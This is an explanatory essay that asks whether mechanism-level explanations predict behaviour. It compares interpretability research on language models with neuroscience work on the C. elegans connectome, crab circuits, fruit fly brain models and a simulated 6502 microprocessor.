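# Do mechanism-level explanations predict behaviour? Comparing the understanding of neural networks with the understanding of human cognition

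## The argument and the terms needed to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of weights. Engineers with access to a model can read every weight and still be unable to say how it will answer a new question, or why it gave the answer it gave. People disagree about whether this means that nobody understands neural networks. They disagree partly about the networks themselves and partly about an older question in the philosophy of science, which is how far an explanation of a system has to help anyone predict it. The human brain is the natural comparison because neuroscientists can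 explain a good deal of how it works but can predict very little of what a person will say next.

### What people disagree about

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the common description of networks as black boxes. They argue that because people designed and built these systems, people know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are meant to approximate. They add that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", will do things that nobody can predict or control, yet experts still understand them. They attribute claims that networks are mysterious largely to salesmanship.

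Alon Zakai, who works in computer science and neuroscience, answered on his blog in June 2026. He accepts much of this argument. Researchers know what a network is for and what arithmetic each part performs, but he says they do not know the algorithms in between. He also does not think understanding requires complete prediction, since a program may crash occasionally without anyone concluding that its programmers do not understand it.

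The dispute is about whether understanding the parts of a neural network is enough to understand the whole. A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is roughly what statisticians call logistic regression. Guest and colleagues ask, in a passage that Zakai quotes, why understanding one such unit should not be enough to understand thousands of them. Zakai replies with the classic result that one unit can only divide its inputs with a single straight cut, so it cannot even compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". With a layer of units between input and output, a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function, and a network run in a loop can in principle carry out any algorithm. Knowing how one unit works is therefore not enough to determine which of a vast number of procedures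 a given network uses. Zakai admits that it is an open question how many of these procedures training actually produces.

Guest and colleagues, as quoted by Zakai, acknowledge one gap in what we know about the model, which is the data it has stored or compressed. Zakai thinks this concedes the point, because data can be compressed in many ways. In an example he borrows from the writer Ted Chiang, the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. How a network handles a new sum depends greatly on whether it has stored the sums or the calculator.

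Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would by default end in human extinction, compare a network's weights to DNA. As AI Frontiers summarises the comparison in its *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), biologists know a lot about cells and can tie some genes to traits, but they would struggle to predict from one person's DNA how that person will behave across many conditions, and AI engineers know even less about how weights relate to behaviour. The analogy is loose because a person's behaviour also depends on decades of experience that the DNA does not contain. The weights of a trained network already include the results of its experience, so someone who cannot read them has all the information but cannot interpret it.

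In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that someone can understand physics, biochemistry and neural firing and still find another person's decisions perplexing, because those descriptions are too low-level. They think the situation with AI is worse, because they believe neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about their models.

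### The argument from the brain

Others have also compared networks with the brain, for different purposes. Two commenters disagreed about the comparison in a Hacker News discussion that Philpax opened in August 2025. sirwhinesalot held that people built language models and know how they work, and that being unable to predict an output is very different from failing to understand the model. He called comparisons with our ignorance of the brain ridiculous, since nobody knows the architecture of the brain as a whole. ninetyninenine replied that scientists understand individual biological neurons too, and that scale is what keeps them from understanding either the brain or the network, and concluded that nobody really understands either. In neuroscience, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) raises the question of why the brain would be any different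 if networks defy understanding.

Put together, such claims yield an argument with four premises.

1. Human cognition has mechanistic explanations. Researchers can name parts of the brain, such as the synapses whose plasticity lets a child acquire language, and say how their activity produces an ability.
2. These explanations do not let anyone predict what a particular person will say or do.
3. People still count them as understanding.
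4. Neural networks are like brains in the respects that matter here.

The same premises can lead to two conclusions. One is that people already understand networks well enough, since a standard that rules out networks would also rule out the brain. The other is that even a successful search for the mechanisms inside networks will not produce the forecasts that safety needs, because the search for mechanisms in brains has not produced forecasts of what people will do. SE Gyges's essay *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, which the Hacker News commenters were discussing, comes close to the second, more pessimistic conclusion. Gyges writes that if researchers understood language models as well as psychologists understand people, they would still not understand the models the way an engineer understands a refrigerator. Without that kind of understanding, it is hard to check that a model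 will do what its makers want.

Both conclusions could be true. The reassuring one depends on calling an explanation "understanding" even when it predicts little, while the gloomy one concerns only prediction and so doesn't depend on how the word is used. Both assume that networks are like brains and that explanations of cognition do not predict behaviour. The second assumption is far too coarse as stated.

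The argument combines premises that different people defend, and hardly anyone in the dispute accepts all four. The commenter sirwhinesalot agrees that one can understand something without predicting it, but rejects the likeness between neural networks and human minds. Another commenter, ninetyninenine, accepts the likeness but denies that we understand the networks. Guest and colleagues reach the reassuring conclusion using the examples of pendulums and databases, and they also object that people apply ideas about the mystery of the mind to machines.

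### Mechanisms and the levels at which people know them

"Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, gives the standard definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. In the heart, the chambers and valves are the entities, contraction is the activity, and the arrangement drives blood in one direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies a closely related definition to neural networks. It argues that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they support intervention, because someone who knows which parts produce a result knows which parts to alter in order to change it. This is a narrower claim than saying that they support prediction in general. The 2000 definition covers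 regular changes from a given starting condition, so it doesn't help someone make a prediction if they can't establish what that condition is.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field Williams and colleagues write about, is the search for mechanisms inside trained networks. These are usually circuits, sets of connected components that each carry out an identifiable part of a task. One of the main tests is ablation, which means switching a component off and observing what changes. Neurologists reason in the same way when they infer a brain region's function from the effects of a lesion.

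Mechanisms nest inside one another. Someone who studies a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity, while someone who studies the cell treats it as a whole mechanism of ion channels that open and close. Williams and colleagues argue that the lower-level description is no more real than the higher-level one. A claim to "know the mechanism" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level. Researchers usually do this with the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in *Vision* (1982). The computational level states what a system does and why. The algorithmic level states how the system represents information and what steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level states what physical parts carry out those steps.

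Zakai illustrates Marr's levels with a chess program. A player with money on a game against it would benefit greatly from knowing something about its algorithm, such as that it looks only three moves ahead, because the player could then lay a trap that takes four. Knowing that the program plays chess, or having its processor on the table, would not help. Researchers mostly lack knowledge of the algorithm for language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for treating next-word prediction or matrix multiplication as an answer to questions about causal mechanisms. Gyges compares this to knowing that rivers are just water, from which one learns almost nothing about any given river. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists also found that the responses of individual neurons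 often do not reveal how a system computes, and they now study behaviour, wiring and whole populations of neurons alongside single cells.

A readable description at the algorithmic level may not exist for every system. Zakai is encouraged by physics, where statistical mechanics taught people things about large collections of particles that they could not see in the equations for a single particle. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt the comparison because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their history, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces that go back to the animal's birth.

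Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such rules for Go. By their account, researchers also could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many to be of use to a human reader. They wrote before most of the work on circuits in language models, and they allowed that someone might find a suitable intermediate language. But better tools would not remove their main reason for doubt. Much of what a competent system knows is a large collection of particular facts that no notation can make small, for instance that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them.

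### What training does and what it leaves behind

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks, is short enough to write down. The weights start at random values. The program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the error. For a language model the correct answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some existing text, and the loss is low if the model gave that token a high probability. Calculus then supplies, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly that way:

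w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step an enormous number of times.

A network with a single weight, w, is simple enough to show the whole training process. It multiplies its input by w and is trained on one example, "input 2, correct output 6", with the loss (2w − 6)² and a learning rate of 0.05. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so the first step raises w by 0.8, to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28, and later steps bring it closer to 3, a value that comes from the example and not from the training rule. Anyone can look at the finished network and see that it multiplies by three, but nobody can do the same for a network with billions of weights that training has adjusted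 together.

A learning mechanism is a process that changes a system through experience. Gradient descent is one, and its counterpart in brains is synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons. A learned mechanism is the machinery that such a process produces, which then generates behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on this distinction. People can understand how a network learns by reading a few pages of code, but the same people do not understand its trained weights. Lillicrap and Kording see no reason why the brain should be different, since it is plastic throughout, and they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

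The distinction matters for the argument from the brain because its opening premise conflates the two. Explaining human language by plasticity describes a learning mechanism, so the fair comparison is with explaining a chatbot's English by gradient descent. Neither explanation describes the mechanism that selects the next word, so neither lets us predict that word. Both may still help with other predictions. Lillicrap and Kording stress that knowing a network's learning rules, architecture and objective lets engineers build variants for new problems, whereas a list of its weights does not.

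People often convey this by saying that networks are grown, not built. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase to argue that interpretability resembles a natural science, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) includes a comparison with someone who has tended a tomato plant but has no idea how it works. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott has mixed feelings about the image because it does not convey what people fail to understand. He prefers to specify that researchers cannot say which abilities will develop when they train a model only to predict words, or why, and that they cannot say how particular weights give rise to particular behaviour. A complete theory of learning might explain which abilities develop without explaining how the weights produce behaviour.

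### Four kinds of prediction

"Nobody can predict what it will do" runs together several forecasts that differ a good deal in difficulty.

| Kind of prediction | What it forecasts | Example: a person | Example: a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | That a system will be able, or unable, to do a kind of thing | Someone without sight will not learn to read ordinary print by eye | A model with no access to a document will not quote its secret password, except by luck |
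| Intervention | What will change if someone removes, stimulates or alters a given part | A drug that raises dopamine will ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease | Suppressing a certain internal activity will correct a certain mistake |
| Statistical | How often something happens across many people, models or occasions | How many of 100,000 drivers will crash this year | What share of a set of exam questions a model will get right |
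| Outcome | What one particular system will do on one particular occasion | Whether this driver will crash on Friday | What the model will reply to this message |

The Transmitter's *Trading places* offers the Parkinson's example as a model of causal explanation: the drug L-DOPA works because it increases dopamine. A neurologist can rely on this explanation without knowing what the patient will do with the restored movement.

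Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in a network where the kinds are just as clearly separate. By late 2024, internet users had noticed that language models tended to call 9.11 bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce had catalogued which sorts of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a chapter of scripture, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model answered correctly. This explains the mistake and supports a successful intervention, but it did not predict the mistake, which users had already found by asking. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but notes that the same repair would have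 been trivial in a five-line Python program. He and Soares judge interpretability work as a whole against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in it meant and could have said with some confidence what changing one would do.

A researcher who already knows what happened can usually explain it with almost any mechanism. The test of a mechanism is therefore what someone predicted from it beforehand, and which of the four kinds of prediction they made.

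### How explanation and prediction come apart

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the conditions that preceded it. If so, explanation and prediction differ only in timing. Anyone who knew those laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted the event, and an account that could not have been used to predict it is an incomplete explanation. This is called the symmetry thesis.

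Michael Scriven attacked it in 1959 with the example of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. When a patient develops paresis, the doctor explains it by the syphilis, and seems right to, because it could not have happened without the infection. Yet if the doctor had examined the patient years earlier, he should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis, because most people with untreated syphilis don't.

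Hempel replied that because paresis is rare even among the infected, infection alone does not explain why this patient got it, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a sweepstake. A fuller account would name whatever else made the difference, and the doctor could have used it to predict the illness. This is a fair reply if "explanation" means a complete explanation, but doctors seldom have complete explanations and still explain illnesses. The incomplete account also supports a firm capacity prediction (nobody free of syphilis will develop paresis), an intervention prediction (curing the infection early will prevent paresis) and, with records of enough patients, a statistical prediction. It does not predict whether a particular infected patient will develop paresis.

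The barometer is a problem for the thesis's other claim, that every good prediction is an explanation. A sharp fall in the reading lets a sailor predict a storm but does not explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. We can tell that the reading does not cause the storm because forcing the needle down brings no rain. Hempel himself was less committed to this half of the thesis.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause can be dangerous. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, an article in Nautilus, describes a team that tried to identify pneumonia patients at low risk, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Neural networks were right more often than any other method the team tried. But another method, which produced rules that people could read, came up with a rule to send home patients who also had asthma, even though such patients are extremely vulnerable.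 The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients such intensive care that they did well. A network trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it. Its predictions would have been excellent until a hospital acted on them and withdrew the care.

Knowledge of a mechanism is useful for predicting what a system will do in conditions nobody has observed. The LessWrong essay *Gears vs Behavior* imagines a statistical model that accurately predicts the turning of a wheel from the turning of a crank, without any information about the gearbox between them. If someone then attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than anyone has by hand, or throws a switch that nobody has touched before, the model has no data for the new situation, but a person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen. Researchers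 call inputs out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from those on which a system was trained or studied.

The essay's historical example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of economic data in which high inflation accompanied low unemployment. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman reasoned from individual people's expectations that the pattern would fail once everybody expected inflation, and it did fail in the 1970s. Their mechanism-level models predicted the breakdown of a successful statistical forecast before it happened.

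Neuroscience now has its own version of this problem, because researchers increasingly use neural networks to model the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that using such models means trading understanding for predictive accuracy. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that there is a fundamental trade-off. Their disagreement only makes sense if accurate prediction and understanding are two different things.

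Scriven's doctor lacks a fact about the patient. A forecaster can also know every law and every part and fail anyway, because small errors grow. Suppose that someone measures the starting position of a system with an error of one millionth of a unit, and that the error doubles every second. After t seconds it is

error(t) = 0.000001 × 2^t

Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the error reaches about one unit after 20 seconds. If the whole range of movement is about one unit, the forecast is then worthless. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten seconds, and a forecast that lasts a minute needs a starting error below a billionth of a billionth of a unit.

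The double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, behaves like this when it swings hard, though not at that exact rate. Zakai reports that Guest and colleagues use it as an example of a system that people understand but cannot predict, and he agrees with them about a single double pendulum. However, this limit applies only to predicting the outcome. A physicist can still make a capacity prediction from conservation of energy, which is that a double pendulum released gently enough will never flip over the top. The equations also allow intervention predictions, such as what shortening a rod will do to small swings. Repeated simulation allows statistical predictions, such as how often a pendulum released from high up will flip within a minute.

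Language models are unpredictable for a different reason. Their weights are exact numbers, so a forecaster who has them faces no measurement error. With the exact message and the random numbers that the program uses to choose among likely words, the forecaster can get the reply by running a copy of the model, barring small hardware effects, but nobody has a way to know the reply without running one. Gyges points out that each word of a poem by an LLM depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and the full set of weights, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a system with nothing wasted may be the entire system. No theory will greatly extend how far ahead anyone can predict outcomes when an error doubles every second, but somebody might find the missing description of a language model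 at the level of its algorithm.

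## Nervous systems and a chip whose wiring is known

Neuroscientists who study small animals have connectomes, which are diagrams of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. A connectome is comparable to a language model's file of weights but less complete. A weight fixes exactly how strongly one unit acts on the next, while a synapse count gives only a rough idea of the strength and does not always show whether the connection excites or inhibits. But researchers can test predictions from a connectome in a living animal.

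### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each one in every animal. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a diagram of the connections between them, traced from electron-microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the diagram left a large gap in its coverage of the nerve cord, and early attempts to fill it assumed without good reason that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the others.

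Touch was an early success for this kind of work. A worm backs away when something brushes its front half and moves forward when something brushes its rear. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the same sort of reconstructions to trace the connections from six touch-sensitive cells, through a few pairs of intermediate neurons, to the neurons that drive the muscles. From the wiring, they identified neurons called AVD as a likely relay for backing up and others called PVC as the likely relay for moving forward. When they killed candidate cells with a laser, the worms lost their responses largely as expected from the wiring. The team had predicted the effects of an intervention, although they already knew the behaviour and which cells sensed the touch. They needed that knowledge because the touch cells also connect to many neurons that probably have nothing to do with the movement.

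Testing the diagram on the brain as a whole took much longer. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used worms whose neurons they had altered to respond to one colour of light and to glow when active. They held each worm still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in its head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first, and 1,310 pairs (6%) met this criterion.

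To find out what the anatomy predicts, the researchers simulated the same stimulations in a model built from the connectome. They estimated the sign of each connection from gene expression and used common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to respond more, but the model's predictions of how much a given neuron would respond were less accurate than guessing the average every time (R² was below 0). A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse between them were functionally unconnected.

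One cause is that anatomy doesn't show a synapse's strength or its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical but in practice excites it with others. When Randi and colleagues fitted the model's synaptic strengths and signs to the recordings, agreement improved but remained poor. Another cause is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to any cell with the right receptor. Predictions from anatomy were somewhat better in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

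The test put the anatomy at a slight disadvantage, because the model's assumptions about timing may be wrong and the altered worms were impaired, crawling at a fifth of the normal speed or less. But Randi and colleagues also found that the effect of the same stimulation varied between occasions and sometimes reversed sign. This is presumably because the effect depends on the animal's state and history, which even an accurate fixed diagram cannot contain.

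Newer models do better because their builders estimate the missing connection strengths from recordings. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow describe a model in which one neuron can act directly on another only where the connectome has a synapse. They fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings of stimulated worms. In worms not used for fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as those responses matched one another. Versions with a shuffled connectome did much worse, so the wiring matters a great deal. Surprisingly, adding connections outside the connectome did not improve the predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on neuropeptides, unless chains of synapses in the fitted model reproduce some of the effects of chemical signalling. The Transmitter, reporting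 on this model and another preprint, still concludes that nobody can infer the flow of information from the synaptic connectome alone. The model's success is consistent with that conclusion, because Creamer's team had to stimulate living worms to get the strengths.

These are predictions about neurons, and predicting behaviour is a further step. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) goes partway towards predicting behaviour by modelling the neurons that command movement. Without input, its simulated neurons for forward movement settle at higher activity than those for reversal, which fits a nervous system biased towards moving forward. Nobody has a model of the whole animal that works at this level. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, say that the data for one would have to come from several kinds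 of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals. OpenWorm's *DD010*, a design document from an open project to simulate the worm, sets a target correlation above 0.5 with the measurements of Randi and colleagues, though a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. The document also has a sensible rule that a simulation fails the test of mechanism if it moves properly but gets the electrical activity wrong.

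### A crab's stomach and the problem of degeneracy

The best evidence on whether a full set of connection strengths measured in one animal would apply to another comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's or lobster's stomach. In one of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Scientists know the neurons and most of the connections between them, and the output is simple enough to describe with a few numbers.

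Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. They reduced it to three model cells, treating the tightly coupled pacemaker neurons as one, and varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of circuits, built with a simpler kind of model, whose cells all started and stopped firing in the same order. Across the set, seven of the 15 settings still ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

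This is degeneracy, the production of the same behaviour by differently built or tuned mechanisms. Simulations alone cannot show that degeneracy occurs in real animals, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Measurements have mostly supported the idea that it does. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* (2019) notes that individual components differ two- to six-fold between animals, even in the same identified neuron. Calabrese (2018), in *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience*, describes the 2004 result as a broadly accepted principle.

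Degeneracy does little harm to predictions under normal conditions, because every circuit does the same thing. The trouble comes when conditions change, and a toy example shows why. Imagine a circuit with two settings, *a* and *b*, whose rhythm is normal when

a × b = 12

Four animals have the settings (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2). The product is 12 in each case, so a researcher who records only their rhythms cannot distinguish them. Now suppose that heat adds 2 to *b* in every animal, and that the rhythm breaks down if the product goes above 19. The products become 16, 18, 20 and 24, so the rhythm breaks down in the last two animals. The researcher could not have used the normal recordings to predict which would fail. Averaging the settings does not help either. The average of (2, 6) and (6, 2) is (4, 4), whose product is 16, so a circuit built with those settings would not have a normal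 rhythm even before the heat.

Real crabs behave in much this way. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) describes how the rhythm speeds up two- to three-fold over a rise of 15 °C while the cells keep firing in the same order and at the same relative points in the cycle. This robustness takes a good deal of tuning. The paper's model had 31 strengths and 24 temperature sensitivities for its components, and random search had almost no chance of finding combinations that survived warming. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that all the crabs in this line of work coped remarkably well with large changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions. Under extreme conditions the rhythms "crashed", and the crashes revealed differences between animals that had been invisible before.

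A biologist who knows this mechanism can therefore predict that a healthy crab's rhythm will survive a warm day, but cannot predict from its normal rhythm how that crab will fail in extreme heat. Statistical predictions about crabs in general are still possible. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 different model circuits with normal rhythms and found that they tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels. To make a prediction about one crab, a biologist has to disturb that crab's circuit and observe the result. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) recommends this approach because a pulse of current that shifts the timing of the rhythm can reveal how strongly particular neurons are connected.

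### The fruit fly

With the crab in mind, one might expect a simulation that uses only a fly's wiring to be hopeless. For some behaviours it works surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a connectome of the adult fruit fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron has a voltage *v*, which changes according to

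dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, the *g* of each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by that amount if the connection is inhibitory, and then fades within milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. At 0.275 millivolts per synapse, it takes at least 26 excitatory inputs close together to cover the 7 millivolts between rest and firing.

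The 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to choose. The rest came from the connectome, earlier measurements and models, and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. Nobody trained the network. Its neurons are silent until the researchers switch some on.

The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and tracked MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) towards food. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one simulation out of 100. They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate a chosen type of neuron. The model predicted that 11 of the 106 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

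That is 101 correct out of 106, but most neurons in the brain do not move the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 of them. Shiu and colleagues openly report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiment, or 84% when this set of neurons is excluded.

Some of the other predictions are more impressive because they contradicted expectations. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, activating them stopped the flies from extending the proboscis to weak sugar water but not to a solution 20 times as concentrated. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same relay neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Judging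 by these counts, either group should excite the relay neuron. In the simulation, only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. Three inhibitory neurons cancel the other group's effect in the model, but the researchers had not yet tested this in animals.

The model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. All the model's neurons start silent, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. The model also missed Usnea, a neuron that flies need for feeding. A genetic experiment suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also has no internal state, so it cannot represent whether a fly is hungry or full. Nearly all its successes are predictions about the effects of interventions, rather than about whether a particular fly will eat the next drop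 of sugar it walks past.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems made a much larger claim. It said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, a cofounder posted a video, the chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views before the company published a technical description. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that this description showed Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body. Eon's numbers of neurons and synapses match those of Shiu's connectome.

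That connectome covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which is roughly its spinal cord and contains the neurons that drive its legs. Critics asked how a brain model without a nerve cord could control a walking body. Whatever replaces the cord in the simulation could make the fly walk convincingly even if the brain model contributed little. By OpenWorm's rule, a video of a moving fly can show that the simulation passes a test of behaviour, but it doesn't test the mechanism. What Eon has shown does not support the claim of an upload.

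Researchers have since done the experiment with a nerve cord. A map joining the fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned this map into a network of 172,433 neurons, keeping Shiu's parameters unchanged. Before running it, they chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down a success criterion for each. To pass, a pathway had to meet its criterion, and the result had to disappear when they rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections. Seven pathways passed, including those for sugar, bitter taste, grooming with the front legs and the response to a looming object.

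A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump, but in the model its signal never reached the jump muscle's motor neuron. In the animal, an electrical junction joins the two cells, but the connectome omits such junctions. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through. Other pathways worked only with some background activity or under strong stimulation of one side. As a rule of thumb, a pathway carried a signal if it supplied about 2% or more of the target neuron's input.

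Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas with obstacles. A randomly rewired version reached 18%. This is good evidence that the wiring contributes to finding an odour, but the network relies on two rules that the researchers wrote to connect it to the world, one of which converts the firing of the leg neurons into steps. Together, the network and rules turn the simulated fly in the wrong direction. Stimulating a steering neuron on one side sent more activity to the legs on that side, which met the criterion set beforehand, but this turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The network's response to smell also had to be adjusted. Any odour activated 68% of the cells that should encode it, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one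 class of synapses to 0.15 of its original value. They knew how far to reduce it because others had measured the percentage of active cells in living flies.

### A chip with nothing missing

A better wiring diagram would have helped in all three animals. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested whether more data would be enough, using a machine about which everything is known. They treated the MOS 6502, the processor family behind the Apple I and an early Atari games console, as if it were an animal. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. Because transistors behave simply and deterministically, a simulation built from this diagram is exact. It can start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and Jonas and Kording used these three games as the chip's behaviours.

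The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of them. A similar result in a brain could easily lead researchers to claim that a region is dedicated to a single behaviour.

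It would be a mistake to call any of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor, because no transistor on the chip is specific to that game. Groups of transistors carry out small operations such as adding two digits, and one game happened to need an operation that the others did not use while starting up. The lesions do support a kind of intervention prediction, namely that removing a particular transistor will make a particular game fail. But Jonas and Kording point out that the findings are unlikely to carry over to another game, and an explanation ought to help with exactly that. An electrical engineer explains the chip by saying that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, stores the result and starts again. Someone who knows this cycle, which the list of lesions does not describe, can work out what a broken adder will do to a program nobody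 has run yet.

Other standard methods did little better. The switching of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as the activity of neurons in the visual system does, but the researchers knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between parts of the chip got some links right but missed others, such as the influence of the accumulator (which holds running results) on the other places where the chip stores numbers. In Marr's terms, the researchers had a perfect account of the implementation but could not work out the algorithm from it. They could still run the simulation to predict everything the chip would do.

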